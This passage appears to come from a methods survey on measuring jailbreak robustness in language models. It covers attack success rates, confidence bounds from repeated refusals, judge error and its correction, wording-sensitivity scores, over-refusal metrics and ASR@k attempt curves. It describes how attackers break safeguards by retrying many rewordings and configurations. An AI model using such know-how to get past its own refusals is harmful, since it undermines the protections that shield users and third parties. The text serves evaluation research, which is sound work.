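The researchers accept that best ASR correctly describes the strongest single configuration, and they want papers to keep reporting it. But they argue that it understates what an attacker with several tries can do, because the attacker can switch configurations and break requests that the best one doesn't. This is their reply to the possible objection that the best configuration is the right thing to report because it represents what an attacker can actually do.

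This is convincing for attackers who can try again, but union coverage also makes generous assumptions. For bijection learning, it assumes that the attacker gets up to 36 tries at every request and can recognise a success. An attacker who gets one try per request and has to use the same configuration for every request can do no better on average than the best configuration.

A second objection is that readers can already work out the variation from the tables in existing papers. The researchers answer that these tables rarely show which requests each configuration broke. At the greatest depth, the PAIR templates broke 53%, 55% and 69% of requests on Mistral-7B. From these rates alone, the share of requests broken by at least one template could be anywhere from 69% to 100%.

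The evidence covers two attack methods and three small open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers left out closed frontier models because of the cost, so the size of the gap for those models is unknown. With a sample of 100 requests, the 95% Wilson interval for 88 broken requests runs from about 80% to 93%, and even if all 100 broke, the true share could be about 96%.

### What an unbroken request proves

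A model that refuses every tested rewording of a request may still comply with an untested one. The number of refusals limits how common successful rewordings can be.

Suppose an evaluator draws k rewordings independently from some population, such as everything that a particular paraphrasing program might produce, and samples one answer to each. Let p be the chance that a rewording drawn in this way obtains compliance. The chance of k refusals in a row is (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

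p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For ten rewordings, the bound is 25.9%, so ten refusals in a row are compatible with one in four rewordings getting the model to comply.

| Refusals in a row | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on p | 25.9% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

From about 30 refusals on, 3 / k is a good approximation.

Much lower failure rates can still matter. If 5% of a request's rewordings work, there is a 60% chance that ten tries will all be refused and the request will look safe. But someone who draws 100 rewordings from the same population has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works.

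The bound requires a random sample. Ten styles that an evaluator picked by hand, like those in the tables for models A, B and C, show how the model reacts to those styles but give no bound for others. Ten slight edits of one sentence are not independent draws from a wide range of phrasings. Even a proper sample gives no information about wordings outside its population, such as literary rewrites when the population contains only plain paraphrases.

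The bound also applies to each request separately. If 100 requests all had a failure rate of 25.9%, about five of them would show no failures in ten tries by luck. An evaluator who listed those five as the model's strengths would be wrong, because the model is just as likely to fail on them as on the other 95.

### How judge mistakes accumulate

Judge errors can also make a sound request look broken. Let f be the judge's false positive rate. If the model refuses all k rewordings of a request and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge flags at least one answer is

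1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 50, a model that refuses everything would, according to this judge, have an average compliance of 1% but a broken-request fraction of 39.5%.

| False positive rate | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

In practice, the errors probably aren't independent. If a judge tends to misclassify answers on certain subjects, its mistakes will fall on fewer requests. It will then wrongly mark a smaller share of requests as broken than the table shows for the same average error rate.

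Missed compliance usually distorts this figure less. A judge that detects 65% of compliant answers will catch at least one of three 96% of the time. But when only one rewording works, as in model A, the same judge will miss 35% of the broken requests.

### Measured error rates

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with the majority label of three people on 596 answers. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, which was trained for this task and was also used by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal. It caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but people agreed with only 83.5% of its flags. Gao's figures imply that it flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. The other three judges were general-purpose models with a judging prompt. They caught only 6–65% of the harmful answers, though people agreed with 81–94% of their flags. Gao did not tune the prompt, so better instructions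 might have helped.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found even more false positives. Measured against human labels, their panel of judge models flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers and missed 16.4% of violating ones. These rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark. If they did, the panel would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, but it flagged only 18.65% of answers to attack prompts. The answers that people labelled were probably harder to judge than the rest.

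The classifier's error rate therefore depends on the kind of answer, and plain refusals are easy to classify. In Maple, Kumar and Tapwal's test of Mistral-7B, the classifier flagged none of the 1,500 answers from the 15 configurations that broke no requests, so its false positive rate on those answers was at most about 0.2%. The 100% union coverage could still include mistakes, because the other configurations may have produced stranger answers that the classifier misread more often.

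Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested four judges on difficult answers, using human labels for more than 6,000 answers that another judge had already flagged. On average, the four judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. They would do better on a complete set of answers, because the sample leaves out the many refusals that the flagging judge recognised. But the flagged answers decide whether a request counts as broken. The researchers also found that an attack method relying on many tries gained disproportionately from false positives.

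The choice of judge can change the results considerably. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same two models. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested a small Qwen model with 10,000 variants of each of 400 requests. One judge marked all 400 requests as broken, while a stricter one left 5 unbroken. When Biroli required both judges to flag the same answer, 39 requests were unbroken.

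Biroli then read a sample of the answers. For the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 answers that only the more lenient judge had flagged were harmful. That judge's false positive rate on these requests was about 1.4%. An evaluator might overlook such a rate in an average, but over 50 independent tries the judge would wrongly mark as broken about half of the requests that never drew a harmful answer.

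### Correcting and checking the labels

For a share of answers, an evaluator can correct for judge errors with a formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method from 1978 for imperfect tests. People label a sample of answers, which gives estimates of the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). The corrected share is then

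(observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge flags 10% of answers, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the corrected share is 5 / 85, or about 5.9%.

The error bar also has to reflect the uncertainty in the two rates. Let p be the observed share among N answers and θ the corrected share. If people labelled m₁ compliant answers and m₀ refusals, the standard error is approximately

√( p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / (TPR − FPR)

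Suppose the 10% comes from 1,000 independent answers, and people labelled 200 refusals and 100 compliant answers. The standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rate on refusals, so when failures are rare, labelling more refusals improves the estimate most.

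The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the labelled sample and the full test. With the MLCommons rates and the 18.65% from the attack prompts, it would give −42%, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such mismatches have a larger effect when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. It also finds that using one labelled sample for two models can bias their comparison if the judge treats their answers differently.

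Gao recommends a simpler correction, as do Schwinn and colleagues, which is to multiply the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. This doesn't suit the broken-request fraction either. If no rewording of a request works, every flag on that request is false, however precise the judge is on other requests. Schwinn and colleagues also advise collecting several flagged answers per request, which makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Biroli's test, the lenient judge alone flagged an average of 145 answers for each of the 20 hardest requests, and nearly all the ones Biroli checked were false positives.

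People therefore need to read the answers that decide the count. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Before the main test, people label a random sample of answers from the same model and the same kinds of rewording, without seeing the judge's labels. The evaluator estimates f and works out 1 − (1 − f)^k for the planned number of tries. Showing that f is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 refusals without a false flag.
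2. After the test, a person reads the flagged answers for each request until they find one that really complies. If none does, the request counts as unbroken. If there are too many to read, the reader stops after a fixed number and the evaluator lists the request as unresolved.
3. A second person checks the borderline cases. In an audit of 80 harmful answers by Gao, one of the two annotators twice overlooked harmful content because of a refusal sentence at the start.
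4. Someone also reads a random sample of the unflagged answers. In Biroli's audit, 3 of 96 answers that both judges had passed were harmful. Scaled up to all 3.8 million such answers, this would be about 119,000, roughly four times as many as among the flagged ones. The estimate is rough, but it shows that a low rate of missed compliance can hide many failures.
5. The evaluator samples several more answers to each wording that a reader has confirmed, to find out whether it works almost every time or succeeded once by luck.

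## Measuring how much refusal varies with wording

A sensitivity score measures how much a model's refusals change when only the wording of a request changes. It measures consistency, so a model can get a perfect score by refusing every request or by complying with every request. Evaluators use these scores to find requests that a model treats inconsistently and to decide how many wordings a test needs.

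### Scores for a single request

Most scores are calculated from the compliance probabilities p_i1, …, p_im of one request's m wordings. The evaluator computes the score for each request and then averages over requests.

| Score | Calculation for one request | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance between p_ij and the request's average | Several answers per wording |
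| Range | Highest p_ij minus lowest p_ij | Several answers per wording |
| Pairwise flip rate | Share of pairs of wordings with different labels | At least one answer per wording |
| 90th percentile | The level that only the worst tenth of wordings exceed | Many wordings, several answers to each |
| Worst-tenth average | Average p_ij of the worst tenth of wordings | Many wordings, several answers to each |

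Suppose a model always refuses six of a request's ten wordings and complies with the other four in 10%, 20%, 30% and 90% of answers. The average compliance rate is 15%, the standard deviation 27 percentage points and the range 90 points. If we label each wording by what the model does in most of its answers, one wording counts as compliance and nine as refusals. Nine of the 45 pairs of wordings then disagree, a flip rate of 20%. The worst-tenth average is 90%, but it is based on only one wording. The 90th percentile is somewhere between 30% and 90%, depending on the convention for small samples, so ten wordings are too few for a useful quantile.

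Papers also use "flip rate" for the share of requests that receive more than one label. This version rises with the number of answers per request. If every answer has an independent 10% chance of compliance, two answers disagree 18% of the time, five answers include both labels 41% of the time, and twenty answers include both 88% of the time. A reader therefore needs to know which version a paper uses and how many answers it compared per request.

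The three example models, with one answer per cell, have these scores:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Standard deviation within requests | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Range within requests | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise flip rate | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-tenth average | 100% | 10% | 20% |

Models B and C are both perfectly consistent, although C complies twice as often.

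### Splitting the variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. It is useful here because it splits into parts that add up to the total.

Suppose an evaluator picks a request at random, picks one of its wordings and samples one answer, y, which is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. Let P be average compliance over the whole table and P_i the average for request i. The distance between the answer and the overall average has three parts:

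y − P = (P_i − P) + (p_ij − P_i) + (y − p_ij)

The first part comes from the request, the second from the wording and the third from chance. Squaring both sides also produces products of different parts. These average out to zero, because the wording differences within a request average zero, and so do the chance differences within a wording. What remains is

P(1 − P) = average of (P_i − P)² + average of (p_ij − P_i)² + average of p_ij(1 − p_ij)

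The left side is the total variance of a yes-or-no result. The terms on the right are the variance between requests, between wordings of the same request, and between repeated answers to the same wording.

Models A and B both have a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In model A, every row averages 0.1, so there is no variance between requests. Each row has one cell 0.9 above its average and nine cells 0.1 below it, so the variance between wordings is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. In model B, the cells within each row are identical, so all of the variance is between requests. Repeated answers add no variance in either model because every p_ij is 0 or 1.

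A fourth invented model, D, complies with a probability of 10% whatever the request or wording.

| Model | Between requests | Between wordings | Between repeated answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

One answer per cell is not enough to distinguish model A from model D, because model D would comply in about ten scattered cells out of 100 and could even produce exactly model A's table. If each model answered every wording a second time, model A would comply in the same ten cells, while model D would repeat only about one of its ten compliances. A user has to find a particular wording to get help from model A, but can get help from model D by resending any wording enough times.

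### Separating wording from chance

Even with several answers per wording, some of the observed spread comes from chance. If every wording of a request has a true compliance probability of 20%, the observed compliance rates will still differ. Their standard deviation will be about 0.18 with five answers per wording, 0.09 with twenty and 0.04 with a hundred.

An evaluator can subtract this noise. Let s² be the variance of one request's observed shares, calculated with m − 1 in the denominator, and let R be the number of answers per wording. An unbiased estimate of the variance between wordings is

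s² − average over j of [ p̂_ij(1 − p̂_ij) / (R − 1) ]

Suppose a model is given four wordings of a request, ten times each, and complies 0, 1, 2 and 9 times. Then s² is 0.167 and the correction is 0.009, which leaves 0.157, or a standard deviation of about 0.40. Chance explains little of this spread. With R = 1, the correction divides by zero, so it can't be estimated from a table with one answer per cell.

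Larsen's repeated tests of unchanged prompts show how large chance variation can be for refusals. The table gives the share of prompts whose five answers at one temperature received more than one label:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
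| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

An evaluator might test Llama at temperature 1.0 on five rewordings of each request, with one answer per rewording, and find mixed refusal labels for a quarter of the requests. The wording might still have had almost no effect, because five answers to the unchanged text would have given nearly the same result.

The amount of chance variation depends on the request. Larsen's analysis of Llama used 20 answers per prompt. Fewer than 80% of the answers agreed for 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 about self-harm. An evaluator could therefore start with a few answers to every wording and collect more where the labels disagree. For Llama, the majority label of three answers matched that of all 20 for 95% of prompts, and the majority label of ten did so for 98%. The majority label describes the model's usual behaviour,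 so a prompt with two compliant answers in 20 counts as refused.

A permutation test can also check whether wording matters. The evaluator shuffles the labels of one request's answers among its wordings many times and calculates the spread after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as much spread as the real data. Suppose one wording gets compliance in five of ten answers and another in none. Shuffling puts all five compliances on the same wording about 3% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. This test also needs several answers per wording, because with one answer each, shuffling only changes which wording has which label and the spread stays the same.

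*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) extends this idea to whole answers. It compares answers by how similar their meanings are, tests whether changing the prompt changes their distribution, and reports an effect size as well as a p-value. The effect size matters because with enough answers even a trivial difference produces a small p-value. A similarity score can also detect a change in how a model words its refusals, even if it refuses just as often.

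### How spread depends on the average

The main flaw of spread scores is that a model can score as stable while complying with every harmful request in every wording. Its standard deviation, range and flip rate would all be zero, because the total variance, P(1 − P), is zero at 0% or 100% compliance. The total variance is about 0.01 at 1% or 99% compliance and 0.25 at 50%. If the developer then trained the model to refuse half of the wordings, it would be safer but score as less stable.

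This also affects how to interpret Larsen's results. He found that prompts with higher compliance had less stable labels, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70 depending on the model, and concluded that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. At least part of the correlation is arithmetic, because the models refused most prompts nearly every time, and a few compliant answers to such a prompt both raise its compliance and lower its stability.

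Training can exploit the flaw too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, separate models that score an answer's safety. They reworded answers rather than requests, and trained six guard models to give all versions of an answer the same score. When the shared target was the mean score, labels changed least often in most comparisons, but partly because training pushed the scores towards "safe", which the paper calls being "robust in a trivial sense". Accuracy on a separate safety test fell by 0.7 points for the larger models and 1.3 points for the smaller ones.

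Dividing by the largest possible variance removes the dependence on the average:

normalised wording sensitivity = variance between wordings / (P(1 − P))

The ratio runs from 0, when wording makes no difference, to 1, when it explains all the variation. Model A scores 1, and models B, C and D score 0. The ratio is undefined for a model that always refuses or always complies, and it is unreliable when failures are rare, because the evaluator then divides one very small number by another.

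Agreement scores have a similar correction:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Larsen's Safety Stability Index shows how much this can matter. For each prompt, the index takes the share of the 20 answers that have the prompt's most common label, then averages these shares over prompts. If every prompt drew its labels from the model's overall mixture, the index would be close to the model's refusal rate, because refusal is by far the most common label. The last column gives Larsen's results adjusted with this value as the agreement expected by chance.

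| Model | Refusal rate | Stability index | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.965 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.944 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 0.17 |

The two Qwen models have the same index but very different adjusted values. Qwen 2.5's non-refusals are usually on prompts where it consistently gives at least partial help. Qwen 3 refuses more often, and most of its non-refusals are exceptions on prompts it normally refuses. Its low adjusted value doesn't make it the least safe of the four models. Evaluators should therefore always report the average alongside the spread, whether or not the spread is normalised.

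### Quantiles and tail averages

Quantiles and tail averages avoid this flaw because they measure the level of compliance. If a model always complies, its 90th-percentile compliance rate and its average rate over the worst tenth of wordings are both 100%.

PromptEval, the method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates quantiles of accuracy over instruction templates. The paper interprets the 5% quantile as the performance a user unfamiliar with prompting might get, the median as typical performance, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. For compliance with harmful requests, the high quantiles correspond to users who are good at finding wordings that get the model to comply.

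But PromptEval averages each template over all test items before it takes quantiles, so in the outcome table these would be quantiles of the column averages. Every column of model A averages 10%, so every quantile is 10% and the model looks unaffected by wording. The "performance spread" the paper describes, the difference between the best and worst template, would also be zero. An evaluator interested in individual requests has to take the quantile within each row first and then average over requests.

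PromptEval's way of saving tests causes a related problem. It gives each template a strength θ and each item a difficulty β, and in its simplest form estimates the probability of success as

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A template that is stronger on one item is then stronger on all of them. Model A's results don't fit this pattern at all, because each style works for a different request. The method may still estimate the column averages well, but the fitted probabilities would not show which wording works for which request.

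The worst-tenth average is also biased upward. Suppose a request has 100 wordings, each with a true compliance probability of 10%, and the evaluator samples five answers to each. The ten wordings with the highest observed compliance rates will average roughly 37%, because the evaluator has picked the ones that happened to get the most compliant answers. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the answers to pick the worst wordings and the other half to measure them. The estimate then tends to be slightly too low, because noise in the first half makes the evaluator miss some of the truly worst wordings.

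A tail score can also reveal rare failures that a standard deviation hides. Pinneri and Louizos tested how Llama Guard 3 8B scored refusal sentences as answers to many prompts. One sentence had a mean safety score of 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a reported standard deviation of 0.0009. Yet on at least one prompt, its score differed from the original refusal's by 0.79. For another sentence, the reported standard deviation was 0.0011 and the largest change was 0.93.

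These numbers probably contain an error. A single outlier of size d among n otherwise equal scores produces a standard deviation of about d / √n. With a change of 0.79, a standard deviation of 0.0009 would therefore require over 700,000 prompts. If the column lists variances instead, one outlier among 700 to 800 prompts would fit both sentences. The standard deviations would then be about 0.03, still small compared with the largest changes.

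Hua and colleagues report figures that fail a similar check. Gemma 2's accuracy, as scored by a judge model, is said to have a range of 0.17 across 12 templates and a standard deviation of 0.005. If n values have a range of r, their standard deviation is at least r / √(2n), which is 0.035 here. The correct range may be 0.017.

### Scores from the model's own probabilities

Some methods compare the model's probabilities instead of labels. *POSIX* (2024) takes two wordings of a prompt and the model's answers to them, and calculates how likely the model would have been to give the first answer to the second wording. If wording doesn't matter, the probability should hardly change. The method doesn't require correct answers, but it does require the model's token probabilities. *POSIX* found that larger models are not necessarily less sensitive to wording, and that adding a single worked example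 to the prompt reduces sensitivity considerably. For refusals, the score may pick up differences that don't matter, because two refusals of the same request can be phrased differently and so have different probabilities.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, developed scores specifically for over-refusal. They built ParaGuard, a set of 10,724 prompts, from 2,000 prompts in three public over-refusal tests. A program wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and kept those that passed three checks:

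- The numerical representations of the two sentences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60.
- The overlap in characters was at most 0.90.
- The combined risk score from three automatic classifiers was between 0.30 and 0.70.

The researchers sent each prompt to the model once at temperature 0 and searched the answers for refusal phrases. For every refused prompt r, they then found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They compared r with each answered prompt a in three ways:

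- Drift is the average distance between the numerical representations of the two prompts' tokens.
- Shift is the average difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens.
- ΔPPL is the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds a text, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The confusion score of the pair is

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × shift + 0.5 × ΔPPL

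CI(r) is the average over the five neighbours. The Confusion Index is the average of CI(r) over all refused prompts. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with a CI(r) of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of CI(r).

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts but had very different Confusion Rates:

| Model | Refused prompts | Refusal rate | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
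|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 499 | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 500 | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |

Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals are much less consistent across paraphrases. The idea behind the comparison is sound, because the same number of refusals can be distributed very differently across paraphrase sets. Mistral's 499 refusals could cover every prompt in about 93 sets, with no inconsistency, or just one prompt in each of 499 sets.

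But the Confusion Rate does not distinguish between these two patterns. The five neighbours come from all the prompts that the model answered and need not be paraphrases of the refused prompt, so a prompt gets a confusion score even if the model refused its whole paraphrase set. The score measures how differently the model processes the two prompts in a pair. It doesn't count flips, since every pair contains one refused and one answered prompt by design. A more distant neighbour can raise the score, which is odd for a measure of contradiction, because a refusal contradicts an answer more clearly when the two prompts are alike.

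The cut-off also exaggerates the difference between the models. Mistral's average of 0.737 is just below 0.75, while Qwen's is more than two standard deviations below it. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 83% of Mistral's and 19% of Qwen's would be above a cut-off of 0.70. Mistral's share would still be higher, but the ratio between the two would fall from about 100 to about four.

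The phrase search may also count some helpful answers as refusals. If only 2% of Mistral's helpful answers contained words such as "cannot" or "sorry", about 200 of its 499 counted refusals would be false. The similarity threshold of 0.60 is also fairly loose, so some paraphrases may differ in meaning from the original prompts.

The paper also reports that Mistral's refusals of low-risk paraphrases are more confused than its refusals of risky ones. The percentages correspond to 19 of 32 refusals in one low-risk group and 5 of 18 in the high-risk group. In another low-risk group, whose wording overlapped less with the original, 3 of 11 refusals were confused, about the same share as in the high-risk group. The difference may therefore come from the overlap in wording rather than the risk, and the counts are small.

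An evaluator could use the existing labels to calculate a more direct score, either the share of paraphrase sets that contain both refusals and answers or the pairwise flip rate within each set. With several answers per prompt and a better judge, either score would show how often wording changes the model's decision.

### Wording compared with other causes

A sensitivity analysis estimates how much of the variation in a result comes from each factor in an experiment. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, used one to study over-refusal. They asked 16 open models to classify texts in three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. Each prompt asked for the view of one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim person, and used one of nine formulations. Testing every combination would have taken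 too many runs, so the researchers sampled ten combinations of persona and formulation for each text.

Their index measures how far the refusal rate moves when one factor is fixed. Let P now be the overall refusal rate and P_x the rate when the factor has the value x. For a yes-or-no result, the index is

average of |P_x − P| / (2P(1 − P))

The measure is 0 when the factor makes no difference to the rate and 1 when the factor determines every result. The denominator corrects for the dependence on the average. The choice of model had the most influence, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt's wording.

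This ranking applies to the average over all models, many of which refused almost nothing. In some models, the formulation had a large effect. In the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of prompts that allowed a free answer, but only 17% overall. Each of the three response formats made up about a third of the prompts, so the model must have refused almost none in the two stricter formats. But the formats require different kinds of output, so they only partly count as rewordings of the same request.

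The index also misses effects that depend on a combination of factors. In model A, the refusal rate is 90% for every style, so the index for style is 0, even though which requests the model refuses depends on the style. The researchers checked their ranking with a regression, but it didn't include combinations of factors, so it would miss these effects too. A low index for wording therefore means only that no formulation changes the overall refusal rate much.

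### Variation from the judge

A sensitivity score includes any inconsistency in the judge. When Hua and colleagues replaced rigid scoring with a judge model on their science questions, the ranking of four open models became more stable across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent formulas was about as consistent as the judge model. This suggests that careless scoring caused the instability, and that a rule-based method can work if it allows for different ways of writing the same answer.

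*JudgeSense* (2026) argues that a judge model may itself be sensitive to wording, and that evaluators should measure this before relying on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each assessed ten questions 20 times with two equivalent sets of instructions. Their verdicts were generally less consistent with the second set, and the majority verdict changed on several questions. Ten questions are too few to estimate how common this is.

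Judging refusals is probably harder than judging accuracy. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to each question, but there is no equivalent reference answer for a refusal. The judge's verdict may also depend on how a refusal is phrased, as well as what it means. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to a sentence that apologised and declined to answer, but 0.41 to one that declined to take part in unsafe conversations. If the model phrases its refusal differently after a request is reworded, such a judge could report a flip even though the model refused both times.

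The same problem affects classifiers that screen prompts. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* examined five of them with a permutation test. If wording doesn't matter, a harmless prompt's score should be equally likely to take any rank among the scores of its paraphrases. The ranks clearly departed from this pattern, and at their default settings the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases. Punjabi then used the paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. This brought the false alarm rate to 11–23%, but the share of real attacks detected fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected only 10–14% of attacks, barely above their false alarm rate. Punjabi tested classifiers, not refusals, but an evaluator could apply the same test to a judge's scores.

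Larsen's data show that the judge can add to the measured variation. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, yet the judge labelled the answers inconsistently for nine of those prompts. Larsen also compared two judges on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He found that 26.8% of prompts received more than one label, but this fell to 17.5% when he kept only the answers on which both judges agreed. The 9.3-point difference is only a rough measure of judge error, because the judges may share some mistakes and leaving out disputed answers also removes borderline answers where the model's behaviour really did vary.

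## Plotting failures against the number of attempts

An attempt curve shows how the share of broken requests grows as an attacker gets more tries at each one. A request is broken if at least one try gets the model to comply. The curve's height at k tries is called ASR@k, and the number of tries allowed per request is the attempt budget.

Average compliance and the broken-request fraction are the two ends of such a curve. Suppose an attacker draws k different rewordings at random from the m in a request's paraphrase set and gets one answer to each. ASR@k is the chance that at least one of them works, averaged over requests. This equals average compliance at k = 1 and the broken-request fraction at k = m, where the attacker has tried every rewording.

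### Calculating the curve from recorded tries

An evaluator doesn't have to run a separate test for each k. Suppose c of the m recorded tries at a request succeeded, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k tries, and C(m − c, k) of them contain only refusals. The estimate for this request is therefore

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

ASR@k is the average of these estimates over all requests. If two of ten rewordings work, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. If fewer than k tries were refusals, C(m − c, k) is zero and the estimate is 100%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to tests of code-writing models, where a task counts as solved if any of several generated programs works.

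For model A, m = 10 and c = 1 for every request, so the formula simplifies to k / 10. For models B and C, c is either 10 or 0, so the result does not depend on k.

| Tries (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Model A's curve crosses model C's at two tries. B and C are flat because rewording never helps the attacker.

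The formula averages over every possible order of the tries, so it describes an attacker who doesn't know which wordings work.

The estimator also works when the m tries are independent draws from a larger population of wordings, but only for k up to m. The estimate becomes noisy as k approaches m. At k = m, a request with one success counts as 100% and a request with none as 0%, though the two may differ only by chance. The error bar comes from the spread between requests, as for the average.

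### The curve for a single request

If every try at a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of k refusals in a row is (1 − p)^k, as before. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

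For small p, an attacker needs about 0.7 / p tries for an even chance of success. Dividing p by ten therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries.

Replacing p with the observed share of successes, c / m, and extending the curve to any k gives an estimate that is too low on average for every k above 1. Suppose a request has p = 1% and an evaluator tries it 100 times. There is a 37% chance that none of the tries succeed, in which case this method predicts that the request will never break, even though 1,000 tries would almost certainly break it.

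### Why a mixture of requests can produce a power law

The curve for a whole test set is the average of its requests' curves, and its shape can differ from all of theirs. Suppose a set has 15 requests, of which eight break in 50% of tries, four in 5%, two in 0.5% and one in 0.05%. The average success rate is 28%. The table compares the share of requests still unbroken in this set with the share in a set where every request has a 28% success rate.

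| Tries | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken, mixed set | 72% | 35% | 15% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Unbroken, equal rates | 72% | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The easy requests break within the first few tries, leaving mostly hard ones. Progress therefore slows, even though an attacker's chance on any given request stays the same from try to try.

From 1 to 100 tries, each tenfold increase cuts the unbroken share of the mixed set to between 40% and 50% of its previous value. If the cut were exactly the same each time, the curve would be a power law:

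1 − ASR@k ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants. A larger b means the unbroken share falls faster. A single request's curve is exponential instead, because each try multiplies the chance of staying unbroken by the same factor.

Earlier researchers had found approximate power laws in attacks on several commercial models and in repeated attempts at mathematics problems. They plotted −log(ASR@k), which nearly equals the unbroken share when ASR@k is close to 100%. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how these power laws could fit with the exponential law for single requests. In data from 159 HarmBench requests, they confirmed that each request's curve was exponential, even for models whose overall curve was a power law.

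They then proved that the overall curve depends on the requests with success rates near zero. It follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), which means that the share of requests with a rate below some small p is proportional to p^b. With b = 0.3, there are half as many requests below 0.1% as below 1%, and a quarter as many below 0.01%. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power-law curve implies this pattern of success rates.

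Without such a supply of ever harder requests, the power law does not last. If all success rates lie between 5% and 50%, the requests near 5% eventually determine the curve, and the unbroken share falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception in the earlier data. The attack broke every request on that model within its budget, and the unbroken share fell faster than a power law. The 15-request set also departs from the power law after 1,000 tries, because it has no request harder than the one with a 0.05% success rate.

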